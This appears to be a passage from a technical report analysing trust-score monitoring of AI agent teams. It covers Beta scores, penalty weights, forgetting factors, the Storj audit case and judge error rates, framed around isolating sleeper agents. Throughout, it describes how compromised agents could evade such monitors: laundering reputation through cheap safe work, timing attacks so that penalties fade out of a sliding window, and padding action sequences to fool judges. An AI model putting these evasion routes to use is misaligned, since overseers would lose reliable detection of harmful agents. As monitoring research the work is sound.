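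| Penalty weight Ψ | Equal-weight threshold | Unsafe results that lead to isolation | Chance of isolating the honest agent | Chance of isolating the sleeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 3 or more | 0.2% | 32% |
| 20 | 0.80 | 2 or more | 2.3% | 62% |
| 50 | 0.90 | 1 or more | 22% | 89% |

Increasing the weight on unsafe acts catches more sleepers but also isolates more honest agents, and raising the threshold gives the same trade-off. This is easy to miss because the penalty widens the gap between the long-run scores of the honest agent and the sleeper, from 0.98 and 0.83 with equal weights to 0.83 and 0.33 with Ψ = 10. But it also makes the scores more sensitive to chance, and an honest agent with two unlucky results out of twelve still gets the same score as a sleeper with two. Telling them apart takes more audits, better audits, or information that the counts leave out.

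### Harm costs more than help gains

The most intuitive argument for the penalty is that one unsafe act can do more harm than many safe acts do good. A leaked password, for example, can cost a company more than a hundred correct functions save it. The standard objection is that the team should estimate how likely an unsafe act is without weighting for harm, and only then account for the harm by choosing the action with the lower expected cost.

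*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states the resulting rule, which also goes back to Elkan. The team should treat an act as unsafe when the chance that it is unsafe exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If letting an unsafe act through does ten times as much harm as blocking a safe one, the limit is 1/11, so the agent needs an equal-weight score of at least 10/11 ≈ 0.91. For deleting a database, the ratio may be a thousand to one, which requires 0.999. For drafting text that a person will check, it may be three to one, which requires 0.75. The same estimate of the agent's conduct works for all three tasks. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for making predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, lists among the main benefits of such probabilities that the user only has to move the threshold when base rates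 or the relative harms of errors change. A score with a built-in penalty lacks this benefit unless the team first undoes the penalty.

At the threshold τ, the team acts as if an unsafe act were Ψτ / (1 − τ) times as bad as blocking a safe one. With a penalty weight Ψ of 10 and τ = 0.3, that is 4.3 times. This ratio equals the penalty weight only when τ = 0.5, though the two are easily confused.

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, treating a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Networks trained with these weights did worse, even by the weighted measure, than networks trained without weights whose predictions were adjusted afterwards. This held at every stage of training and in every run, and a second experiment on ordinary images gave the same result. They attribute this to the weights reducing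 the incentive to learn fine distinctions. The result doesn't carry over to a Beta score, because the score learns no such distinctions and the equivalence above shows that the penalty loses no information. It would matter to a team that trains its own auditor and is considering weighting missed attacks heavily in the training.

A defender of the penalty can fairly argue that a team with a single threshold loses nothing by using the penalty. Adjusting one weight may even be easier than explaining why an agent with a score of 0.80 must be removed. The objection to the penalty is valid when the same score controls access to several tools, or when people read it as a probability.

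Distrust also has drawbacks. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had language models play a survival game in which checking a teammate's work costs a coin and relying on a wrong answer can be fatal. If no agent commits to an answer, the game eliminates one at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking its teammates almost six times per game even when they were reliable. It had the worst results in every scenario with failures, and 99% of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision rather than from misplaced trust.

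### Unsafe acts are rare and telling

A better argument for the heavier penalty is that an unsafe act is stronger evidence than a safe one if honest agents are seldom unsafe. Suppose honest agents are unsafe in 1% of interactions and compromised agents in a sixth of them. An unsafe result then multiplies the odds that the agent is compromised by (1/6)/0.01 ≈ 16.7, while a safe result multiplies them by (5/6)/0.99 ≈ 0.84. It takes about sixteen safe results to cancel one unsafe result. Bayes' rule therefore gives the two results unequal weights when the task is to decide whether an agent is honest or compromised.

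An equal-weight score can also count unsafe results more heavily than safe ones if the threshold is high enough. At a score of 0.94, an agent needs about sixteen safe results to make up for one unsafe result, even with no extra penalty (Ψ = 1). A team that sets its threshold there gives unsafe results the weight they deserve. With a penalty, the number of safe results needed at the threshold is Ψτ / (1 − τ), which is only 4.3 for Ψ = 10 and τ = 0.3. The argument therefore supports a strict standard, which a team can set through either the threshold or a penalty weight.

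The argument also weakens quickly as honest agents make more unsafe mistakes. If they are unsafe in 5% of interactions, about nine safe results are enough to cancel one unsafe result, and at 10% fewer than seven are enough. Language models do make such mistakes, which is also the argument against isolating an agent at its first flagged act.

### Good conduct is cheap to produce

An adversary can also do good work to offset harm, which Ye and Steinhardt (2026) call reputation laundering in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. They simulated marketing agents, competing chatbots and fishing fleets, and let the agents in each simulation report each other for breaking rules. Models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, with no training on reporting, filed false reports against their competitors in two of the three simulations. Ye and Steinhardt's remedy gives each agent a Beta score for the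 accuracy of its reports, starting at Beta(2, 1), which has a mean of 0.67.

With equal weights, an agent can stay above its starting score forever while almost a third of its reports are false. With a penalty weight of 3, fewer than one in seven can be false, because each false report takes six accurate ones to offset. Laundering therefore requires more accurate reports, but it is still possible. With equal weights, a threshold of 6/7 would have the same effect, which follows from the equivalence.

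If good conduct takes an adversary almost no effort, requiring more of it to offset each unsafe act is also a weak deterrent. An agent that handles routine requests all day can produce sixty safe interactions almost as easily as six. Giving little credit for easy work, as Jøsang and Ismail suggested for cheap sales, addresses the problem more directly. DynaTrust's context weight partly does this, since an agent that earns trust on routine tasks and attacks in a critical one faces a larger effective penalty.

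Ye and Steinhardt make the penalty grow with each offence. The penalty is 3 for the first false report, 6 for the second, 9 for the third, and so on. An agent that wants to file 300 reports without ever dropping below its starting score can include at most 9 false ones, compared with 42 under the fixed penalty and 100 under equal weights. Changing the threshold cannot reproduce this rule, because the tenth offence counts for more than the first. For any constant share of false reports, however small, the score eventually falls towards zero.

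Unfortunately, that includes honest agents. An agent that is wrong in 1% of its reports would have a score of about 0.86 after 1,000 reports and 0.40 after 10,000. The simulations lasted only fifteen rounds, too short for this to show. A long-running team would need to forget old offences or cap the penalty.

In those simulations, the growing penalty did better than equal weights in 10 of 12 settings. Ye and Steinhardt did not test a fixed penalty on its own, so we can't tell from this comparison how much a constant weight contributes. They also varied the size of the growing penalty's first step. A step of 3 gave the best results in six of nine settings and a step of 1 in none. The results were noisy, with only four runs per setting. In one setting, performance fell, rose and fell again as the step increased from 1 to 7.

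*Secure IoT Routing* (2022) tests another rule that a threshold can't reproduce, for networks of small devices that pass on each other's data. Past behaviour counts for less over time, but bad behaviour loses weight more slowly than good behaviour. The order of events therefore affects the score, and two agents with the same totals can end up with different scores. Of the variants with unequal rates, 79% did better than the best variant with a single rate.

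Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, are concerned with what penalties do to honest agents. In their simulated market, language models write product listings, and the platform sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. If the penalty is proportional to the complaints, an honest seller's reputation settles at

1 − penalty strength × rate of mistaken complaints / recovery rate

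If 5% of buyers complain by mistake, honest sellers' reputations settle at 0.90 when the penalty strength is twice the recovery rate, and at 0.60 when it is eight times the recovery rate. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise only complaints above the usual level of mistakes. They also penalise sellers with high reputations more harshly, reasoning that buyers check trusted sellers less and so catch fewer of their lies. The Beta rule tends to do the opposite, since the agent with the longest record loses least from one unsafe act.

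### How people weigh failures

People often react more strongly to failures than to successes, and a Beta distribution with a separate weight for each can describe this fairly well. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) used data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. The drones' threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang fitted a starting belief and the two weights for each person, and the weight for failures was usually larger. The model's typical error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two earlier models. It fitted poorly for some participants whose trust swung up and down, and for four who reported almost no trust throughout.

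*TIP* (2023), a model of trust in teams of several people and robots, keeps the two separate weights. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) adapted the model to 25 teams, each with three people and an AI assistant, that answered trivia questions together and divided influence among their members. The model predicted that division less accurately than assuming everyone had equal influence.

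Some designers have taken a specific ratio from this kind of research. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training simulated agents that both cooperate and compete, lowers trust three times as fast as it raises it, and cites studies of marriages, repeated games and faulty products in support. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) reports a median ratio of exactly 3 across 78,125 configurations of its trust model and treats this as confirmation. But both rates in this ratio appear to be settings of the model. If so, the median mostly reflects which settings the researchers tried.

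Even a well-measured human ratio would not justify a penalty weight for agents, because it describes how people respond to failures, and they may respond too strongly or too weakly. The drones' unreliability in the experiment was also constant and harmless, whereas a sleeper agent times its unsafe acts. A team that needs a penalty weight has to derive it from its own costs, error rates and threshold.

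Language models do not decide whom to trust by a weighted count either. In Chen's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at a teammate that had failed twice in a row, but only 24% at one whose two failures were far apart, although the second teammate had failed more recently. A count without forgetting would give the two teammates the same trust score, and one with forgetting would give the second a lower score.

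## The starting belief and the memory of the score

A higher safe count reduces how far an unsafe act lowers an agent's score. Part of the count comes from the starting belief, which the team chooses before any audit, and the rest comes from the past safe interactions that the system still counts. The higher the total, the more harm the agent can do before the team isolates it.

Suppose an agent at Beta(α, β) commits *k* unsafe acts in a row, in tasks with a context weight of 1. Its score is then α / (α + β + *k*Ψ), which lies below the isolation threshold τ once

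*k* > (α × (1 − τ)/τ − β) / Ψ

With a penalty weight of 10 and a threshold τ of 0.3, each unsafe act uses up 10 × τ/(1 − τ) = 10 × 3/7 ≈ 4.3 units of safe count, whether the agent earned those units or started with them.

### What a new agent starts with

The table applies this formula to agents that turn harmful before their first safe result, again with Ψ = 10 and τ = 0.3:

| Start | Starting score | Score after one unsafe act | Unsafe acts in a row to isolation |
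|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Beta(20, 1) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 5 |
| Full trust, α0 = 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Full trust, α0 = 20 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Full trust, α0 = 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 234 |

The starting score is a poor guide to how much harm the team will tolerate from an agent. Three of the five agents start with a score of 1.00, but after a single unsafe act, one of these scores falls almost to zero while another barely changes. That tolerance depends on α0, the number of safe interactions the team credits to an agent in advance.

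With a small starting count, one mistaken audit can isolate an honest new agent. From Beta(1, 1), an unsafe label on any of the first four audits isolates the agent, because even three safe results followed by an unsafe one give a score of only 4/15 ≈ 0.27. If the audit wrongly flags one honest act in fifty, about 8% of honest agents would be isolated within their first four audits. A larger α0 prevents this, but it gives the same tolerance for unsafe labels to an agent that was compromised before it joined.

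A team that has audited similar agents can take the starting belief from their records. Suppose earlier coders on the same model passed 95% of their audits on average, and their individual rates had a standard deviation of 0.05. Solving the variance formula of the Beta distribution for the total gives

α0 + β0 = 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05² − 1 = 18

and so a start at Beta(17.1, 0.9). This belief counts safe and unsafe results equally. If the team then applies a penalty weight of 10 to new audits, it should also multiply the 0.9 by 10, since those unsafe results would have counted tenfold had they happened under the new rule. The start becomes Beta(17.1, 9), with a score of 0.66, and isolation takes four unsafe acts in a row. Such records describe how agents behave in ordinary work, which is exactly what a sleeper agent imitates, so they justify tolerance for honest mistakes and nothing more.

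### DynaTrust's starting values

Li and colleagues set every agent's initial trust score to 1.0. The mean α0 / (α0 + β0) equals 1 only if β0 is zero, but a Beta distribution requires both parameters to be positive. With β0 = 0, the density contains the factor 1/(1 − *p*), which grows so quickly near *p* = 1 that the area under the curve is infinite. No constant can scale that area to 1, so the starting belief is not a proper distribution.

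The arithmetic still works, and both parameters are positive once the first unsafe act adds the penalty to β. Until then, the score stays at exactly 1.0 and doesn't reflect how many safe results the agent has accumulated. If α0 is 1, an agent with five safe results and an agent with 500 both score 1.0, but one unsafe act at Ψ = 10 lowers the first agent's score to 0.38 and the second's to 0.98. A designer who starts agents at full trust therefore also needs to state α0, which Li and colleagues do not do.

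DynaTrust's list of experimental settings adds to the uncertainty because it gives α = 0.95 and β = 0.25 as the best values from a search over many combinations, without defining either symbol. If these are the starting counts, the initial score would be 0.95/1.20 ≈ 0.79, which contradicts the stated 1.0. After three safe results, the score would be 3.95/4.20 ≈ 0.94, which fits a case study in which the replacement agent's trust was about 0.95 during its first three turns. A start at 1.0 would have left it at 1.0. But the two numbers could equally be settings for another part of the system, since 0.25 is also the lower end of the range in which DynaTrust treats an instruction as ambiguous.

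The same case study allows a rough estimate of DynaTrust's penalty weight. In it, the trust score of a sleeper-agent coder dropped sharply at an attack on turn 7, partly recovered, dropped again at later attacks and crossed the threshold only at turn 69, when it was 0.226. The estimate assumes one audit per turn, a start near Beta(1, 0) and no forgetting. After six safe results, an unsafe one leaves the score above 0.3 only if the penalty weight is at most about 16. At least one of the study's 20 attacks came after the coder's removal, so at most 19 came before it. With 19 attacks and 50 safe turns, a score of 0.226 requires a weight of about 9, and fewer attacks would require a higher weight. A weight between about 9 and 16 would therefore fit. Starting counts of 0.95 and 0.25 give almost the same range, but a much larger α0 would shift it upwards.

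### Credit from a long clean record

A score that never forgets lets an agent save up credit without limit. From Beta(1, 1), ten safe interactions bring an agent to Beta(11, 1) and a hundred bring it to Beta(101, 1). With Ψ = 10 and τ = 0.3, the formula gives

- from Beta(11, 1): (11 × 7/3 − 1) / 10 ≈ 2.5, so isolation takes 3 unsafe acts in a row
- from Beta(101, 1): (101 × 7/3 − 1) / 10 ≈ 23.5, so isolation takes 24

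After a thousand safe interactions it takes 234, and after ten thousand it takes 2,334. These figures assume that the audit catches every unsafe act.

A larger penalty weight lowers all these numbers, but the pattern remains. At Ψ = 50, an agent with a thousand safe interactions can still commit 46 unsafe acts before a 47th isolates it.

### Forgetting old evidence

The usual remedy is the forgetting factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks both counts before each update. With a context weight of 1:

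- after a safe result, α becomes γα + 1 and β becomes γβ
- after an unsafe result, α becomes γα and β becomes γβ + Ψ

A result that lies *n* audits back keeps a weight of γⁿ. The safe count of an agent that is always safe therefore approaches

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

and cannot grow beyond it, unless the starting count was higher, in which case it shrinks towards this limit. With γ = 0.95, the cap is 20, so an agent with ten thousand safe interactions holds no more credit than one that has just completed a hundred.

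Starting from a full record of safe acts, *k* unsafe acts in a row leave α at γᵏ / (1 − γ) and raise β to Ψ(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ). The common factor cancels in the mean, and the score is γᵏ / (γᵏ + Ψ(1 − γᵏ)). With Ψ = 10 and τ = 0.3, the agent is isolated once γᵏ is below 0.81, the equal-weight threshold that corresponds to this penalty. The last column shows what a short memory costs. It gives the standard deviation of the equal-weight score for an agent that is safe 90% of the time and never changes:

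| Forgetting factor γ | Most safe evidence an agent can hold | Score after one unsafe act | Unsafe acts in a row to isolation | Random swing of the equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.47 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.65 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.91 | 21 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 210 | 0.007 |

The score swings because only a small number of results still carry weight. An equal-weight score with forgetting is about as steady as a plain average over the last (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) audits, which is 39 audits at γ = 0.95 and 1,999 at γ = 0.999. A team can set γ to 0.9 to isolate a veteran after two unsafe acts, but this will also isolate honest agents by chance. An honest agent that is unsafe in 2% of its interactions, at random, has two unsafe results in a row about once every 2,500 interactions.

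Forgetting limits a burst of attacks much better than a slow series of them. An agent that attacks once in every six interactions still ends up with a trust score around 0.33 at Ψ = 10, whatever the forgetting factor. Forgetting also shortens the penalty for a single attack. At γ = 0.95, an agent with a full record falls from 1.0 to 0.65 after one unsafe act and is back above 0.95 after 44 safe ones. Without forgetting, an agent that falls from 0.95 to 0.65 needs 200 safe acts to return to 0.95.

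A sliding window is a cruder form of memory that keeps only the last *n* results. With a window of 100 audits, the same penalty and threshold, and no starting counts, the team isolates an agent with 19 unsafe results in the window, in any order. The rule is easy to explain, but the system must store every result in the window, whereas exponential forgetting needs only the two counts. An unsafe act also keeps its full weight until it leaves the window, so an attacker who knows the window's length can wait for that to happen.

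### When forgetting makes the score more accurate

Forgetting discards evidence, which is a mistake if the agent's conduct never changes. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, worked out when forgetting is worthwhile. They assumed that an agent moves at random between hidden states, each with its own chance of a good result. They then derived the average squared difference between the estimate from a Beta score with forgetting and the true chance of success on the next interaction.

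ElSalamouny and colleagues' main example is an agent with four states, whose chances of success are 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The agent stays in its current state with a probability they call stability, and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random. When stability is below one half, it is best to forget nothing, because the agent is likely to have changed state by the next interaction and its long-run average predicts the result better than its recent results do. At a stability of exactly 0.25, every state is equally likely next, and a score with complete memory makes no error in the long run. Above one half, some forgetting helps. Above 0.9, the error depends very strongly on γ, and at a stability of 1, when the agent never changes, complete memory is best again. They conclude that forgetting is sensible only for agents that rarely change state.

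By this standard, forgetting suits some compromised agents better than others. An agent with a corrupted memory stays corrupted, so its latest results are the ones that count. But if an agent's trigger appears at random in one message out of six, its presence in the last message doesn't affect its chance of appearing in the next, and the agent's long-run average is the best estimate available from the labels.

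Choosing γ is the difficult part. Buchegger and Le Boudec suggested 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of observations over which conduct stays constant, but ElSalamouny and colleagues point out that nobody had offered a way to estimate *m*. With a sleeper agent, the attacker sets *m* by deciding when the agent's conduct changes.

They also use a slightly different rule, in which the starting counts of 1 and 1 stay fixed and only the audit results fade. This keeps the score away from the extremes. At γ = 0.5, five good results give a score of 0.75, compared with 0.86 for a plain count, and one bad result then lowers it to just under 0.5. An agent with no bad results cannot exceed 0.75 at that setting, so a team that required 0.8 for access to a tool would exclude every agent. If the starting counts fade too, as in the rule above, their influence disappears over time, with less than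 1% left after 100 audits at γ = 0.95.

A hidden Markov model assigns a probability to each hidden state and updates it after every result. In one example from ElSalamouny and colleagues, an agent in its normal state succeeds 95% of the time and has a 1% chance of leaving that state at each step. In its bad state it succeeds 5% of the time and has a 25% chance of returning to normal. After a long run of successes, the probability that the agent was in the bad state is, by Bayes' rule, 17% after one failure, 75% after two in a row and 96% after three. A run of a thousand successes gives the same figures as a run of fifty, because the model doesn't keep a count of past successes.

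That paper used the hidden Markov model only to represent the agent's real behaviour. In *Probabilistic trust models in network security*, ElSalamouny (2011) later compared a two-state hidden Markov model directly with the Beta score by simulating the four-state agent and using each method to estimate its next result from sequences of 200 observations. The hidden Markov model was more accurate when the agent changed state often. For stable agents, it was still more accurate at most values of γ, but the Beta score was slightly better within a certain range. ElSalamouny found no formal way to locate that range without already knowing how the agent behaves.

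The hidden Markov model also has difficulty with sleeper agents, because it learns its states from long sequences of observations and a sleeper's record before the first attack contains no example of the bad state. A team would have to assume the probabilities of switching and of harm, or estimate them from other agents. Both models also use only the order of results and ignore the circumstances of each interaction, which matter most for an agent that reacts to a trigger. *Modeling Context Aware Dynamic Trust Using Hidden Markov Model* adds these circumstances and reports better predictions than earlier methods on real and synthetic auction data.

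### Forgetting bad conduct more slowly than good

Some designs use two forgetting factors, as in the routing networks of *Secure IoT Routing*, so that an unsafe act stays in memory longer than a safe one. Write γs for the factor on the safe count and γu for the larger factor on the unsafe count. If an agent passes a share ρ of its audits, the expected counts settle at ρ/(1 − γs) and Ψ(1 − ρ)/(1 − γu). In the long run the agent is therefore treated as if the penalty weight were

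Ψ × (1 − γs) / (1 − γu)

With γs = 0.98 and γu = 0.99, this factor doubles the effective penalty weight from 10 to 20. The trust score of an agent that passes 95% of its audits then settles at 0.49 instead of 0.66. A designer who adds slower forgetting to an existing penalty may not realise how much stricter the system has become.

The second factor makes an unsafe act lower the score for longer. If an agent with a full safe count of 50 commits one unsafe act at Ψ = 10, its score falls to 0.83. After 100 further safe interactions, the score is 0.93 with the two factors and 0.97 if both counts fade at 0.98. An attacker who waits for each attack to fade before making the next therefore has to wait longer.

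If the system applies the rule at every time step instead of at every audit, idle agents lose trust. An agent at Beta(50, 10) that does nothing for 50 steps drifts from 0.83 to 0.75, because its good record fades faster than its bad one. Some loss is defensible, since the team's information about the agent is out of date, but a specialist that the team seldom calls would lose influence just for being idle. If a single forgetting factor applied to both counts, including their starting values, an idle agent's score would not change.

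### How Storj tuned its audit score

The storage network Storj has published an unusually full account of how it chose these settings for a working system. It uses the same arithmetic to score storage nodes instead of language models. Independent operators run the nodes, which store pieces of customers' files, and the network audits a node by requesting a piece. The node's answer is either right or wrong, while an agent's message is seldom so easy to judge. A node that loses data usually has a broken disk, whereas an unsafe agent may behave well until it encounters a trigger.

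Storj's *Reputation scoring*, which introduced the method, builds on Jøsang and Ismail's system. In its simulation of a node whose success rate drops from 90% to 80% after a year, the score fluctuated more the further the forgetting factor was from 1. The network later used a forgetting factor of γ = 0.95, started nodes at α0 = 1 and β0 = 0, and permanently removed them at a score of 0.6. A node with a perfect record reached that threshold after ten failures in a row, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599. A new node that failed its first audit fell to 0.49.

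Operators were unhappy with the results. In the forum thread *Tuning audit scoring*, an operator who posts as BrightSilence listed the problems. Scores fluctuated even when a node's losses stayed the same, and when a node was removed depended on luck. Some nodes that had lost more than 10% of their data avoided removal almost indefinitely. An operator who saw the score rise after a repair could also wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

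BrightSilence's original proposal used different weights for successes and failures. According to *Tuning audit scoring*, a Storj developer replied that the company preferred equal weights because they give the score a definite meaning, namely the chance that the node will pass a random audit, with recent history counting more. This made it easier to check the settings against reality and to use the score in larger models of the network. BrightSilence accepted the argument. Storj did not need a heavier penalty for failures because a stricter threshold has the same effect.

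The developer then turned the task into two numbers. A node that had lost 2% of its data should almost never be removed, and a node that had lost 4% should almost always be. He and BrightSilence tried settings in a simulation of up to 10,000 audits per node:

| Setting | Removed at 2% loss | At 3% | At 4% | At 5% | Failures in a row to removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: γ = 0.95, threshold 0.6 | 1.6% | – | – | 4.3% | 10 |
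| First proposal: γ = 0.987, threshold 0.89 | 0% | – | 25% | 80% | 9 |
| γ = 0.999, threshold 0.95 | 0% | – | 36.4% | 100% | 52 |
| Final: γ = 0.999, threshold 0.96 | 0% | 21.73% | 99.77% | – | 41 |

The old setting hardly distinguished good nodes from bad ones. A node with 5% loss scores around 0.95, far above the threshold of 0.6, so only a chance cluster of failures could remove it, and such clusters also hit nodes with 2% loss. With γ = 0.999, the score stays close to the node's true success rate, so the threshold can be set close to that rate too. At 2% loss, the score averages 0.98 with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the average is more than six standard deviations above the threshold of 0.96. At 3% loss, the average is between two and three standard deviations above the threshold, and some nodes fall below it by chance. At 4% loss, the average equals the threshold, and nearly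 every node eventually falls below it.

"Sooner or later" meant 2,906 audits on average for the nodes with 4% loss. That is practical for a network that audits a node thousands of times, but few agents in a language-model team will ever have that many audited interactions. A team therefore cannot expect to distinguish such similar rates of harm, whatever settings it chooses.

The developer's first proposal included a grace period of 50 audits, during which no node could be removed. The final plan in *Tuning audit scoring* drops it because starting at α0 = 1,000 and β0 = 0 protects new nodes just as well. This α0 equals the cap 1/(1 − γ), so a new node gets the same credit as one with a long perfect record. That is reasonable when most failures are accidents, but in a team of agents, a newcomer with a hidden trigger could make 40 attacks before being removed.

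Storj adopted the final plan unchanged. Cannon's (2022) code change in *satellite/reputation* raised the default forgetting factor from 0.95 to 0.999 and the threshold from 0.6 to 0.96, set the starting counts to 1,000 and 0, and reset the scores of all nodes not already removed from the network. It kept the old factor and threshold for a separate score that covers unexplained errors. The announcement *New audit scoring is live* confirms the new threshold and gives the number of failures in a row as 40, as does Storj's *Why is my node disqualified?* The exact figure is 41, because 0.999⁴⁰ is slightly above 0.96.

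In DynaTrust's terms, an equal-weight threshold of 0.96 corresponds to a penalty weight of 56 with an isolation threshold of 0.3. Storj's rule therefore allows only a small share of failures, but it reacts slowly to a node that suddenly fails every audit. The developer wanted that reaction to take more than ten audits but fewer than hundreds, so that an operator would not lose the node because of a temporary fault.

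Operators doubted that 40 audits were enough for this. The score's memory is measured in audits rather than hours, and the network audits large nodes far more often than small ones. One operator estimated in *New audit scoring is live* that 40 audits would take about ten minutes on his node, too little time to notice a frozen disk or a loose cable. BrightSilence had pointed out in *Tuning audit scoring* that a new node might need weeks to collect 52 audits. Likewise, the same forgetting factor can make the score cover only a few minutes of a busy coding agent's work but several months of a rarely used specialist's.

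## Audit errors and the size of the penalty

The Beta update treats every audit label as correct, but language-model auditors make mistakes in both directions. A false flag labels a safe act unsafe and adds the full penalty weight Ψ to an honest agent's unsafe count. A miss labels an unsafe act safe, so the agent gains trust from the harm it did. If an agent is unsafe in a share *u* of its interactions, and the audit has a false-flag rate *f* and a miss rate *m*, the audit flags the agent at the rate

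*q* = *u*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *u*)*f*

In the long run the trust score depends only on *q*. An agent that does harm in 5% of its interactions under a perfect audit ends up with the same score as a harmless agent that the audit wrongly flags in 5% of its interactions.

### What the audit sees

An auditor cannot detect a fault that does not change the text it reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk, generated runs that were correct by construction, and inserted one fault at a time into copies of them. A 14-billion-parameter judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 33 of 100 clean runs. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. These flags do not show that the judge detected the faults, because it read identical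 text in the clean versions of those runs and flagged them just as often.

When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. However, it was poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge always caught one of these promises, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs. A smaller 8-billion-parameter judge with the same instructions flagged every clean run. When an auditor does this, an honest agent's score falls towards zero at any penalty weight.

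DynaTrust's auditors judge one instruction at a time, so they have trouble detecting harm that spans several messages. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found this problem in a working agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the automatic gate reported none. In a typical test conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To see the danger, a judge has to compare the allergy with items the customer chose earlier.

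The judge in that system did describe many of the defects, writing 114 notes about faulty carts or confirmations across 220 conversations. But it could grade only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the notes under brand voice. The gate did not use these grades. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. A trust score connected to this gate would have risen after all 220 conversations, whatever the penalty weight, because there were no recorded failures for the weight to multiply.

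### How often judges err

*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) compared five judges on 5,219 records of agents using tools, drawn from four collections. Its counts of right and wrong verdicts show that error rates vary widely by judge and collection. GLM-5.2 wrongly flagged only 1% to 4% of the safe records, but it missed 12% of the unsafe ones in the R-Judge collection and 69% in MCPHunt, which tests whether agents carry data across boundaries between services. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly flagged 26% to 78% of the safe records, and JEV, which picks from fixed answers and writes no explanation, wrongly flagged 8% to 25%. These rates are for complete records, so they apply only roughly to single messages.

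A judge sometimes returns no usable verdict. In the ATBench500 collection, GLM-5.2 failed to return one for 28% of the unsafe records but only 5% of the safe ones. Counting these missing verdicts as safe raises the miss rate from 23% to 44%, while counting them as unsafe raises the false-flag rate from 2% to 7%.

A judge built for safety can also fail on an unfamiliar kind of harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, a widely available safety classifier. It missed 15% of a curated set of violations and 46% of the attacks that injected instructions into an agent's working material. Its false-flag rate was about 10% in both tests.

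Some honest agents receive more false flags than others. *StepGuard* (2026) examined 307 false flags from a guard that checks each tool call. Harmless uses of sensitive tools accounted for 44% of them, and another 26% involved suspicious material that the agent had handled safely. An agent that manages a database will therefore probably collect more false flags than one that drafts text, and an agent may lose trust for correctly resisting an attack. The guard's misses had more varied causes, including overlooked malicious intent, misunderstood tools and risks that built up over several steps.

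Giving a judge model more context doesn't always make it more accurate. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), five judge models tried to distinguish real successes from runs in which the agent falsely reported success. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving Claude Sonnet the full task specification changed its score from 0.640 to 0.632. The judges tended to treat long, complex sequences of actions as evidence that the work was done. A compromised agent could presumably exploit this by adding unnecessary steps.

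A fixed rule can be a better auditor than a language-model judge when harm leaves a definite trace. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a language-model judge and a rule-based check rarely gave different results. When they did, the judge had rated a run safe although the rule had detected a change such as a leaked document. Mohammadi's eight rules flagged no clean runs and caught every fault of four types, but they caught none of the other two types, including the invented promises.

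### The range of workable penalties

An agent that the audit flags at rate *q* settles at a score of (1 − *q*) / (1 − *q* + Ψ*q*). It stays above the isolation threshold τ only if

*q* / (1 − *q*) < (1 − τ) / (τ × Ψ)

With a trust threshold τ of 0.3, an honest agent stays above the threshold only if *q*, the rate at which the audit wrongly flags it, is below 19% at a penalty weight of 10, 4.5% at 50 or 2.3% at 100. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the complete DynaTrust system wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks on average. An honest agent flagged at that rate would settle at a trust score of 0.82 with a weight of 10, but 0.31 with a weight of 100, where a rise in *q* to 2.3% would push it below the threshold.

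Write *q*h for the rate at which the audit flags honest agents and *q*c for the rate at which it flags compromised ones. The penalty weight spares the first group and catches the second in the long run if

(1 − τ)/τ × (1 − *q*c)/*q*c < Ψ < (1 − τ)/τ × (1 − *q*h)/*q*h

False flags lower the upper limit on the penalty weight, and misses raise the lower limit. For a sleeper that attacks in one in six interactions, the minimum weight rises from 11.7 to 25.7 if the audit misses half the attacks. The ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit doesn't depend on the threshold τ, so changing τ can shift the range but cannot make it proportionally wider.

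The table applies this to the measured error rates, again with τ = 0.3. It assumes honest agents that are never unsafe and a sleeper that attacks in one interaction out of six:

| Judge | Test material | False flags | Misses | Workable Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | R-Judge | 0.8% | 12% | 12.9 to 306 |
| GLM-5.2 | TraceSafe | 4.2% | 40% | 15.0 to 53 |
| GLM-5.2 | MCPHunt | 2.1% | 69% | 31.4 to 110 |
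| JEV | R-Judge | 7.5% | 15% | 9.1 to 28.7 |
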